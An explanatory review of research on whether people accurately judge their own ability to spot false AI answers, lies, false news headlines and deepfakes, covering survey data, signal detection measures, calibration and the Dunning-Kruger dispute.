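# How accurately people judge their own ability to spot false AI answers

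## What does it mean to know how well you spot false answers?

A false AI answer is an untrue statement by an AI system, whether or not it sounds plausible. When the system made the content up, people often call it a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses that word for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information and can arise without anyone meaning to deceive. People who read a false answer judge whether it is true and feel more or less confident in that judgment. Their confidence matters because someone who is sure repeats the answer or builds on it, while someone who is unsure may look it up. Psychologists study how well confidence matches accuracy as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They measure this match separately from the accuracy of the judgments themselves.

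In October 2025 West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham in England, passed a false AI answer to a city committee. The committee was advising on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's written report said the club had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee from the force had traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and had called it "an AI hallucination". The officers' confidence can be inferred only from their conduct. They reported the match as fact, apparently with approval from the top of the force. By Cooke's chronology, the committee first advised the ban on 16 October,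 and the match appeared in a report of 24 October, which the committee wanted so that it could reconsider the question. Some press accounts, such as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, nevertheless tie the invented match to the ban.

After officers wrongly took the sentence to be true, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, was also wrong about where it came from. He told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle* reports that he had blamed one person's Google search before he admitted in January 2026 that the error came from Copilot.

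### Truth and origin

Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from judging whether an AI produced it, though studies of "spotting AI" often merge the two. Deepfakes are videos, images or voice recordings that AI made or altered to look or sound authentic. Tests that use them measure whether people can tell that AI was involved. Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that an AI wrote the answer, and needs to know whether it is right.

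In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he had written. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems that members of two community groups had written about environmental change, and it did not measure memory or contain that figure. Illingworth knew the summary was AI-generated, but he caught the error only because the paper was his own. He thinks he could not have caught such an error in someone else's paper from the summary alone.

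People can also tell whether a human or an AI wrote something without knowing whether it is true. Shao recounts how Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, repeated as fact a satirical April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. A reader who always recognized machine-made text could have traced the claim to the original story, correctly judged that a human wrote it, and still not known that it was false. The same reader could correctly label 100 chatbot answers as AI-made without learning which of them are false.

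For recordings, judging whether an AI made something overlaps with judging whether it is false. A video of a politician's speech counts as evidence because a camera supposedly recorded it, so anyone who finds that an AI made the video loses the reason to believe that the speech took place. But a sentence can be true whoever or whatever wrote it, so results from deepfake tests apply to chatbot answers only by analogy.

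### How good people say they are

Pollsters have asked the public about both tasks. The largest recent survey to ask directly about origin is by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. But only 3% were extremely confident that they could tell, while 9% were very confident, 35% somewhat confident, 35% not too confident and 18% not at all confident (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2024) had found that 27% of adults were confident that they could spot AI content online.

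Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), conducted in February, measured confidence in a different ability, that of using chatbots. Among chatbot users, 37% were extremely or very confident in that ability, and 86% said they used chatbots to search for information. Someone can be very good at getting answers from a chatbot but poor at telling which ones are wrong.

The closest national figure on judging truth is about health information. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 56% were confident they could tell true from false in health information from AI chatbots (14% very confident and 42% somewhat confident). In an earlier KFF poll, 56% were *not* confident, but that question covered chatbot information of every kind, so the difference may be due as much to the wording as to a change in public confidence.

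People who turned to AI for health information at least monthly were more confident than the rest, 69% against 51%. Practice may have improved their skill, confident people may use chatbots more, or familiarity may raise confidence without improving skill. A survey of this design cannot separate these explanations. Another KFF result suggests that respondents were partly rating their trust in the source. About 80% felt able to tell true from false in what a doctor tells them, compared with 61% for what they see on social media. Few patients can check a diagnosis, so the higher figure for doctors probably reflects trust in doctors more than skill at catching their mistakes.

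The wording of a survey question matters when interpreting the percentages. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults that summer, found that only 20% thought it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Someone who thinks checking is hard in general can still feel "somewhat confident" that they can do it.

KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few people check what they read. The supporting figures cover only people who use social media for health information, 36% of whom follow up with a doctor every time or most of the time. KFF did not publish a comparison of how often confident and unconfident people check. The larger limitation is that these pollsters asked people to rate their own ability but did not test it, and a rating such as "somewhat confident" cannot be compared directly with a test score. To find out whether people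 judge themselves accurately, researchers need items they know to be true or false, and a scoring method that people cannot exploit with a lazy strategy.

### Discernment and response bias

Suppose two people judge the same 100 chatbot answers, 80 of them true and 20 false. Judge A accepts every answer and is right 80% of the time, despite catching no false ones. Judge B catches 15 of the 20 false answers and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 true ones, so B is right on 15 + 72 = 87 answers, or 87% of the time. The gap in accuracy is only seven points, and it depends heavily on the mix of answers. With equal numbers of true and false answers, A's accuracy would fall to 50%, while B, catching and wrongly rejecting answers at the same rates, would still be right 82.5% of the time.

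Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates what a judge can tell from what a judge tends to say. Suppose that each answer leaves the judge with some impression of wrongness. The impressions vary from answer to answer along a bell curve, and the curve for false answers sits higher than the curve for true ones. The judge says "false" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and its usual measure is d′ (read "d-prime"):

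**d′ = z(share of false items caught) − z(share of true items rejected)**

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For judge B, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.96. The formula doesn't work for judge A, because both of A's shares are zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this problem by moving shares of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward before they calculate d′. But A has no discernment, because A treats all 100 answers alike, and a judge who rejects true and false answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

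Response bias is the position of the threshold, the judge's general leaning towards one verdict. Its common measure is c:

**c = −½ × [z(share of false items caught) + z(share of true items rejected)]**

A positive c here means a leaning towards "true". Judge B has a c of about 0.30. A more suspicious judge catches 18 of the 20 false answers but also rejects 20 of the 80 true ones. This judge's d′ is again 1.96, which means the same ability to tell true from false, but c is −0.30. The suspicious judge gets 78 answers right, nine fewer than B. B scores higher because most of these answers are true, which favours a trusting reader. If the answers were about drug doses, and accepting one false answer could do more harm than rejecting several true ones, many people would prefer the suspicious judge.

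The number of false items readers catch cannot by itself show how well they tell false items from true ones. A warning that makes readers distrust everything will raise that number without changing d′.

### Measures of confidence

Item confidence is how sure a judge is of one verdict, and researchers usually collect it as a percentage after each item. Self-rated ability is how good judges say they are at the task in general, either in absolute terms, as in the polls above, or compared with other people ("better than 70% of users"). Someone can rate their general ability as low and still be 95% sure of a given verdict.

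Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right. If a judge is well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Suppose judge A is 80% confident in every verdict and is right 80% of the time, but catches no false answers. A is perfectly calibrated. Judge B is 99% confident every time and right 87% of the time, which makes B overconfident by 12 points. B judges the answers better than A does, but has a less accurate view of their own accuracy.

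A judge's errors of confidence can cancel out in an average. Someone who gives half their verdicts at 100% and half at 60%, and is right on 80% of each, has an average confidence of 80% and an average accuracy of 80%, hence no overconfidence at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap within each group without its sign, and average the gaps by group size:

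**ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|**

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k, N is the total number of verdicts, and accuracy and confidence are averages within the group. The ECE is 0 for judge A, 0.12 for judge B and 0.20 for the judge whose errors cancel out.

Judges A and B each have the same confidence in every verdict, so neither can tell which of their own verdicts to doubt. Judge C gives the same verdicts as B, but is 95% confident in 80 of them, of which 76 are right, and 55% confident in the other 20, of which 11 are right. C is calibrated because the share of right verdicts in each group matches C's confidence (76 of 80 is 95%, and 11 of 20 is 55%). C's confidence also helps distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, averaging 89.9% on right verdicts and 67.3% on wrong ones. This ability to distinguish them is called resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity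 in much of psychology.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers caught, of 20 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| True answers rejected, of 80 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Discernment (d′) | none | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 12 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Resolution (confidence when right minus when wrong) | 0 | 0 | 22.6 points |

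Resolution helps when there is time to check a few answers. If C looks up the 20 verdicts in which C is 55% confident, C will correct 9 of the 13 mistakes and end with 96 right. B has no reason to check one verdict before another, so B would have to pick 20 at random, which would find between two and three of the same 13 mistakes on average.

A person can also have good resolution but poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who says 100% on every correct response and 99% on every incorrect one. This person's confidence separates right from wrong responses perfectly but is far too high on every mistake. The example also shows a weakness in measuring resolution as the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses, which would be only one percentage point here despite the perfect separation.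 A common alternative, the type 2 AUROC or AUC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the imagined participant, about 0.78 for judge C, and 0.5 for judges A and B, whose confidence doesn't help distinguish their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that researchers use "calibration" in two senses. In one, which they illustrate with ECE, stated rates match observed rates. In the other, which is the same as resolution, confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Judge A passes on ECE but fails completely on ranking, so a reader who sees a group described as "well calibrated" has to check which sense is meant.

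AUC2 depends partly on how skilled the judge is at the task, and Servajean and Servajean wrote their paper largely to make this point. A judge with a high d′ gets clearer evidence about each item, and the same evidence feeds the confidence rating, so one judge may show more resolution than another only because they are better at the task. Meta-d′, a measure that Moran and Whiting credit to Maniscalco and Lau (2012), corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who wastes no information, would need to produce the judge's confidence ratings. Because meta-d′ and d′ share a unit, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio. A judge with a d′ of 1.96 and a meta-d′ of 0.98 has an M-ratio of 0.5, and has used only part of the available evidence when rating their own verdicts. The M-ratio is normally at most 1, but it can be higher if the judge picks up more evidence between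 the verdict and the rating.

Servajean and Servajean applied the measure to three AI models. On one task, in which the model had to say whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either of the other models, but the differences in M-ratio were inconclusive. Being much better at a task therefore doesn't always bring a clear gain in self-knowledge. Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible verdicts, and it relies on the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory. Researchers have also recently disputed whether the M-ratio is really independent of skill and of a general habit of high or low confidence. The M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, because d′ is its denominator.

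### Two questions about confidence and accuracy

Studies test whether confidence predicts accuracy in two ways. Some compare people, to see whether those who are more confident are better judges. Others compare one person's verdicts, to see whether the ones that person is surer of are more often right. The two methods can give different results, as they do for B and C. B is on average 12 points more confident than C but no more accurate, so confidence doesn't predict accuracy between the two of them, though it does so strongly within C's own verdicts.

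Groups can also show one kind of self-knowledge without the other. Fifty people might all give C's verdicts but use the percentage scale according to temperament, so that one says 99% and 80% where another says 75% and 51%. Each of them has good resolution, but average confidence across the group is unrelated to accuracy because all of them are right 87% of the time. Another fifty might differ widely in ability, with each person having learned their own success rate and stating it every time, so that someone who is right on 60% of items always says 60%. In this group, the more confident people are reliably the better judges, but no one's confidence helps in deciding which of their verdicts to check. Pooling all the verdicts from both groups into a single correlation would give a positive number that described neither group.

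The comparison between people matters to anyone choosing a judge, such as a company hiring raters whose choices between answers are used in preference training of AI models. For someone using a chatbot alone, with time to look up only one answer in five, the comparison within a person matters. A study that answers one of these questions doesn't answer the other, and self-rated ability, which Pew and KFF measured, is relevant only to the comparison between people.

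A judge with good resolution may still lack self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting asked 20 AI models, across six sets of test questions, whether they could answer each item. On factual questions, the models' responses largely matched on which items were hard and differed mainly in how often they were yes. Once the researchers removed the items on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance weakened sharply, and a model's responses about itself matched another model's results about as well as its own. People may differ from AI models, but a person could also get a high resolution score just by noticing which questions are hard for everybody. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether a person's confidence predicts the accuracy of their own verdicts better than it predicts the accuracy of other people's.

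## Do people who think they are good at spotting lies and false news do better?

Psychologists first studied this question with lies. In a typical experiment, judges watch or listen to several speakers. After each one, they decide whether the speaker lied and rate how sure they are. The researchers then average each judge's confidence, count the judge's correct answers, and correlate the two across judges. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and an r of 0 means neither measure helps predict the other.

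In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 independent samples and found an average correlation (r) of .04 between people's confidence in their judgments and their accuracy, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If confidence and accuracy both follow bell curves, the more confident of two randomly chosen judges would also be the more accurate about 51% of the time (½ + arcsin(r)/π), compared with 50% by chance.

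### Lies

The link between confidence and accuracy is weak partly because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who worked in real time without training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Catching 47% of lies while mistaking 39% of truths for lies gives a d′ of about 0.20, compared with 1.96 for judge B in the first section. Their c was about 0.18, which indicates a leaning towards "true". Adults are about equally inaccurate when judging children. *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a meta-analysis of 45 experiments, also found an average accuracy of 54%, along with a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy.

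Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, asked whether people fail to spot lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones. Across 153 samples, they found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (r = .59). If honest speakers seem incompetent nearly as often as liars do, people who rely on that impression will feel sure of their judgments but often be wrong.

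Short tests weaken the correlation further, because differences between scores on a few items are mostly luck. Suppose a group of judges takes a test with 16 speakers, and their true success rates average 54%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chance alone would move a score by about 12.5 points, so real differences between judges would account for only about 5% of the variation in scores. Even if every judge knew their own success rate exactly, the highest correlation a researcher could expect would be the square root of that share, about .23. With 140 speakers, it would be about .58.

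Judges in these experiments also rarely learn which of their verdicts were right, so they cannot discover their success rate. Everyday life is not much better, since a successful lie usually stays hidden. This explanation is plausible, but evidence from other tasks does not clearly support it. *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy* (Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev, 2022) analysed 213 data sets, mostly from laboratory tests of perception and memory, and found an average correlation of .22 between people's average confidence and average accuracy. Neither feedback after each trial nor the number of trials made a significant difference to this correlation. However, every participant completed at least 20 trials, and the average was about 500, so the result has little bearing on tests as short as the invented one.

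DePaulo and colleagues also found that people were more confident when they judged a message to be truthful, whether or not it was. This can make the overall correlation between confidence and accuracy close to zero, even if the two are related when honest and lying speakers are considered separately. For example, someone who says "true" confidently and "lie" hesitantly will be more confident when right about honest speakers but more confident when wrong about liars. Battista (2019) found this pattern in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, where confidence rose with accuracy for truth-tellers and fell with it for liars. This is a problem for anyone whose job is to catch falsehoods, because they would be most confident when accepting a statement as true.

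The findings so far concern which judges are more accurate, rather than which of their verdicts are. Smith and Leach (2019), in *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, objected that researchers had drawn conclusions about single verdicts from correlations between people's average confidence and average accuracy. Smith and Leach compared individual verdicts instead, and found that high-confidence verdicts were more accurate than low-confidence ones. But Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence-accuracy relation*, re-analysed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants, using the measures earlier researchers had used, and found no relation between confidence and accuracy in any study on any measure.

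Signal detection theory suggests why the two teams could disagree. Suppose lies and truths are equally common, the judge has no leaning, and an impression falls t standard deviations from the judge's threshold. The probability that the verdict is right is then

**P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′t))**

With a d′ of 0.20, a verdict at the threshold is right 50% of the time, a verdict one standard deviation away 55%, and a very firm verdict, two standard deviations away, 60%. So the theory predicts, as Smith and Leach argue, that more confident verdicts should be right more often, but for people this bad at the task the difference is small and easy to miss. It should be much larger where people can tell true from false.

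### Ranking oneself on false news

People are much better at judging headlines than at catching liars, so they have more ability to recognize in themselves. The largest test of whether they recognize it is *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021). It used two surveys that the polling company YouGov ran around the 2018 US midterm elections. YouGov selected and weighted the 8,285 total respondents to resemble the US population.

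Each respondent who returned for the second wave of a survey rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, laid out as they would appear on Facebook, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). Eight came from mainstream outlets, and four were false stories that at least one fact-checking organisation had debunked. Half of each kind suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. The researchers measured discernment by subtracting a respondent's average rating of the false headlines from their average rating of the mainstream ones, so someone who believes everything or nothing gains no advantage. In the first survey, mainstream headlines averaged 2.68 and false ones 1.90, a gap of 0.78 points. In the second, the gap was 0.62. The researchers then converted each score to a percentile, so a respondent at the 80th percentile had done better than about 80% of the sample.

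After the headlines, respondents rated themselves against other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100, first on their general ability to recognise made-up news and then on how well they had done in the study. The two ratings correlated at .73, and the researchers averaged them.

On average, respondents placed themselves at the 69th percentile, and fewer than 12% put themselves in the bottom half. By the researchers' scoring, 73% overrated themselves, the average overestimate was about 22 percentiles, and one respondent in five overrated themselves by 50 percentiles or more. Self-ranking was barely related to performance, with a correlation of .08 in one survey and .10 in the other. By the formula above, this means that of two people, the one with the higher self-ranking is the better judge about 53% of the time.

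Men overrated themselves more than women did, and Republicans more than Democrats. People who knew less about politics also overrated themselves more, but age made no difference.

Respondents rated their ability to recognise made-up news, but their scores also depended on how far they trusted mainstream headlines. This mismatch probably inflates these figures a little, since someone who distrusts nearly everything may spot the false stories, rightly rate that ability highly, and still get a poor score. It can't be the main explanation, though, because respondents who overrated themselves also found false headlines more believable than other people did, and they differed more from others on the false headlines than on the mainstream ones.

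Lyons and colleagues also examined whether overconfident people were more likely to visit false news sites, using data from respondents who had let YouGov's partner record their web browsing on a laptop or desktop computer. About 6% or 7% of these respondents visited at least one of several hundred sites that earlier researchers had identified as producers of false news. In the first survey, people near the top of the overconfidence scale (the 95th percentile) were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people near the bottom (the 5th), after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. The second survey showed no significant link, but it had browsing data for only 767 people, and the link reappeared when the researchers pooled the two surveys. Overconfident people were no more likely than others to visit mainstream news sites, so they were not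 just heavier readers of news.

The researchers also asked respondents who used Facebook how likely they would be to like or share each headline, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first survey's model, respondents who were 50 percentiles more overconfident scored about 0.33 points higher on intention to like or share false headlines, or about 0.45 points higher if the headline suited their party. Respondents only stated their intentions, and having just rated each headline's accuracy may have made them more careful than usual. A third test used four claims about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, two true and two false. Overconfident respondents were worse at telling the true claims from the false ones, although they did not believe the false ones significantly more.

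These findings do not show that overconfidence *causes* anyone to read or share false news. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge this and note that seeing a lot of false news may instead cause people to misjudge how well they detect it.

Overconfidence is also hard to separate from poor ability here, because it is measured as self-ranking minus actual ranking. A person who is bad at judging headlines scores as overconfident unless they also rank themselves low. A link between "overconfidence" and sharing false stories could therefore mostly reflect poor discernment. To check, the researchers used only the part of self-ranking that actual ability did not explain. People with inflated self-rankings still reported more willingness to share false headlines in both surveys. The link with website visits held only in the pooled data, and the links with poorer discernment, both in sharing and on the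 Kavanaugh claims, disappeared. When the researchers entered both self-ranking and actual ability, only ability significantly predicted visits to false news sites. They suggest that two self-rating questions measure perceived ability less precisely than 12 headlines measure real ability, which would hide part of the effect of perceived ability. That may be so, but the evidence for a separate effect of overconfidence is strongest for stated willingness to share and fairly weak elsewhere.

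### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

Lyons and colleagues present their results as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who perform badly at a task are also unaware of it, because noticing their errors takes the same knowledge as doing the task well. Researchers usually support this claim by sorting people into quarters by test score and plotting how each quarter ranked itself. In Lyons and colleagues' surveys, the bottom quarter placed itself at the 63rd or 64th percentile and the top quarter at the 74th.

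Critics reply that such a chart appears even when poor performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. Gignac and Zajenkowski make this argument in their 2020 paper, *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. Krueger and Mueller had argued in 2002 that one could predict the errors from people's general habit of rating themselves above average and the tendency of extreme scores to be partly luck.

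If everyone claimed to be at the 72nd percentile regardless of skill, people in the bottom quarter, whose true average is about 12.5, would overestimate themselves by about 60 percentile points. People in the top quarter, whose true average is about 87.5, would underestimate themselves by about 15. A chart of these results would seem to show that the worst performers are especially unaware of their own ability, even though good and bad performers in this example know equally little about themselves.

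| | Average actual percentile | Error if everyone claims the 72nd | Self-ranking in Lyons and colleagues | Error in Lyons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | about 12.5 | about +60 | 63 to 64 | about +51 |
| Top quarter | about 87.5 | about −15 | 74 | about −13 |

The real respondents judged their own rank only slightly better than the imaginary ones. The top quarter ranked itself about 10 percentiles above the bottom quarter, whereas perfect self-knowledge would have produced a difference of 75. The bottom quarter's error was larger than the top quarter's partly because respondents generally overrated themselves. If every self-ranking is lowered by 19 percentiles, so that the average is the 50th, the bottom quarter overrates itself by about 32 percentiles and the top quarter underrates itself by about the same amount.

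Luck in the scores also produces a similar chart. Suppose everyone knows their true rank exactly, but the test is so short that scores correlate with true ability at only .5. Many people in the bottom quarter scored below their true ability by chance, and the group's true average rank is about the 32nd percentile. They report their ranks correctly, but compared with their scores, they appear to overestimate themselves by about 20 percentiles on average. The top quarter appears to underestimate itself by the same amount. Lyons and colleagues used only twelve headlines, so their data must contain some of this effect, though they do not report how much.

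Noise cannot explain the average overestimate, because bad luck for some respondents is offset by good luck for others, so it cannot raise a whole sample's average self-ranking to the 69th percentile. Nor can the overestimate be explained by most people really being above average. A few very low scores can pull down the mean so that most people beat it, but respondents ranked themselves by percentile, and no more than half of a population can be in its upper half.

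The correlation also remains weak after allowing for noise in the test. Noise hides part of any real link, so the true correlation is probably higher than .10. But even if only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real ability, correcting for this would raise it only to .20. This evidence does not support the claim that the worst judges are especially lacking in self-knowledge. Lyons and colleagues note the dispute and cite work suggesting that real differences in self-knowledge, general self-flattery and statistical artefacts all contribute to the effect, which may well be right for other tasks. To find out whether it is right for news, researchers have to measure how people's confidence varies from one headline to the next, and check whether it is a poorer guide to accuracy among people who do badly.

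A smaller survey fits the same reading. Yu Tian and Lars Willnat surveyed 1,014 American adults in 2023, as Dolan (2025) reports in *News finds me*. Of those who thought they were better than others at recognising fake news, nearly 40% were worse than average at telling it from real news. If the belief had no connection with ability, the figure would be about 50%.

### Confidence in single headlines

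Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, used a much longer test. Their 500 participants, recruited from an online research platform in equal numbers from four age groups, saw 70 true and 70 false headlines. They said whether they believed each one and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not confident" to "very confident". They correctly judged 79% of the true headlines and 81% of the false ones, with an average d′ of 1.82, about nine times the figure for lies.

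With that much discernment, the formula from the section on lies gives a very different result. A verdict one standard deviation from the threshold should be right 86% of the time, and a verdict two standard deviations away should be right 97% of the time. An ideal observer's confidence would fully reflect this difference, and the participants' confidence came fairly close. Their average M-ratio, the share of the available evidence that a person's confidence captures, was 0.86. Dobbs and colleagues note that an earlier study of statements about COVID-19, by Helen Fischer and others, found the same average.

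The researchers also tested the Dunning-Kruger claim directly, by sorting participants into quarters by d′ and comparing their M-ratios. People who were bad at judging headlines used their confidence about as efficiently as people who were good at it. The worst performers initially appeared to have the best insight, but this was another artefact. The M-ratio has d′ as its denominator, so it is inflated for people whose d′ came out low by chance. To correct for this, the researchers ranked people on the odd-numbered headlines and measured insight on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The difference disappeared both times, and the data favoured "no difference" by factors of about five and eight.

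Dobbs and colleagues conclude that even people who mistake a false headline for a true one "are aware that they might be wrong". This is a stronger claim than an M-ratio can support, because the measure does not show whether people's confidence is low enough when they are wrong. The participant from the first section who says 100% when right and 99% when wrong would score very well on it. The researchers also could not have checked calibration, because they did not ask for confidence as a percentage.

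*The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation* (Geers, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports insight that was at least as good in a sample of 1,191 Americans, whom YouGov had surveyed in up to 12 waves over six months of 2019. Every two weeks, researchers picked 20 political stories that were spreading widely on social media, half of them true, and turned each into a short statement (Dolan, 2024, *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*). Participants said whether each statement was true and how sure they were. People were likely to meet these claims at the time, so the test was more lifelike than one that uses old headlines.

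Geers and colleagues found that people's insight into political claims was close to the ideal M-ratio of 1, although before the analysis they had registered a prediction that it would fall short. Their model gave a 99.9% probability that the population average lay between 0.9 and 1.1, the range they treated as equivalent to the ideal. They had also expected people who trust their intuition about facts to have less insight, but the data showed a very weak relation in the opposite direction (a rank correlation of .08).

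### Political claims that cut the wrong way

People who have good insight on average can still have poor insight on some kinds of claim. Geers and colleagues found no credible difference in insight between Republicans and Democrats across all statements. They did find one on "discordant" statements, where favouring one's own side leads to the wrong answer. For a Republican, these are false statements that favour Republicans and true statements that favour Democrats. On these statements, Republicans and conservatives had considerably less insight than Democrats and liberals, even after the analysis accounted for how well each group judged the statements. A likely reason is that partisan feeling both leads people to the wrong answer and makes them confident in it, though this alone would not explain why one party is affected more than the other.

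Dobbs and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found no party difference in insight across their full set of headlines, and Republicans did slightly better on a politically balanced set of 64. But they grouped the balanced headlines only by which party each one favoured. For a Republican, the pro-Democratic group combined 16 true headlines, which are discordant, with 16 false ones, which are the opposite because doubting them is both agreeable and correct. This grouping would largely hide a weakness confined to discordant headlines. The two teams also used different samples and news from different years, so the asymmetry needs to be replicated with the same categories before anyone relies on it.

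Knowledge may matter more than party. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* describes research in which knowledge of political facts, such as who the Speaker of the House is, predicted the accuracy of people's confidence better than political orientation did. Well-informed liberals and conservatives were very similar. The research used plain factual questions, and the researchers warn that emotional or slanted material might give different results.

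These measures are better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. Rahnev (2025) compared the existing measures of metacognition and found that most give poor agreement when the same person is tested again on another occasion. A high M-ratio on a single headline test is therefore weak evidence that a reader has a lasting ability to judge their own accuracy.

### Ranking people and ranking headlines

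For news, comparing people with each other gives almost the opposite answer (a correlation of about .10) from comparing each person's own judgments (an average M-ratio of 0.86). Dobbs and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differ from those of Lyons and colleagues. Their own participants rated a verdict they had just made, while the YouGov respondents looked back over a whole test. The YouGov respondents also had to compare themselves with other Americans, whose answers they had never seen. A person can doubt a headline without keeping count of such doubts, and even an exact count would not tell them the national average.

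Jin and colleagues' analysis helps to separate these explanations because its participants rated their confidence in single verdicts and never ranked themselves against others. Across people, average confidence still correlated with average accuracy at only .22. So confidence is a weak guide to who is more accurate even when nobody has to guess how well others do, partly because people who feel equally sure may choose different ratings. The even lower figures for self-ranking on news suggest that guessing about others weakens the correlation further, but laboratory tasks and headlines differ in too many ways for the gap between .22 and .10 to confirm this. A cleaner test would collect both kinds of rating from the same people on the same headlines.

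Difficulty could also matter. Dobbs and colleagues describe their headlines as relatively easy, and people tend to misjudge their accuracy more on harder tasks. Half of the headlines were false, whereas most news people see is true. If false stories become rarer or more convincing, a larger share of readers' remaining mistakes may be false stories that they confidently judged true. Tests with easy headlines, half of them false, may therefore overstate how well confidence helps readers find those mistakes.

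## Do people know when a deepfake has fooled them?

People watching a deepfake of a stranger have only the picture and sound to judge by, whereas they can check a headline against what they know about politics. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) asked 210 people, most of them British, to each watch 16 clips of unknown actors, about ten seconds long, and say whether each clip was a deepfake. The researchers chose clips that AI detectors find hard to classify, and told participants that each had a 50% chance of being fake.

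One group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do. Members of a second group could win £3 for a correct verdict, and a third group got neither. The groups averaged 9.3, 9.2 and 9.1 correct verdicts, and neither the warning nor the money made a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 57.6%. The d′ was 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for lies and 1.82 for headlines in the studies above. Participants called 67.4% of the clips authentic, although they knew that only half were. These figures imply that they caught about 40% of the deepfakes and wrongly rejected about 25% of the authentic clips.

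Köbis and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. After each clip, participants stated their chance of being right, from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. Their answers averaged about 78%, 20 percentage points above their accuracy. At the end, they guessed how many of the 16 clips they had judged correctly, and earned 50p if they were within one of the true number. They overestimated here too, but only by about 0.18 standard deviations on average. If people's errors had a standard deviation of three or four clips, that is about half to three quarters of a clip, or three to five percentage points.

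The least accurate participants overestimated their totals the most (r = −.475). Köbis and colleagues link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect but note that such a correlation is often partly mechanical. As in the news surveys, a low score by itself raises measured overconfidence. If guesses varied as much as scores but were unrelated to them, the correlation would be −.71. Participants also had little real difference in skill to notice, since luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and the actual figure was 11.6.

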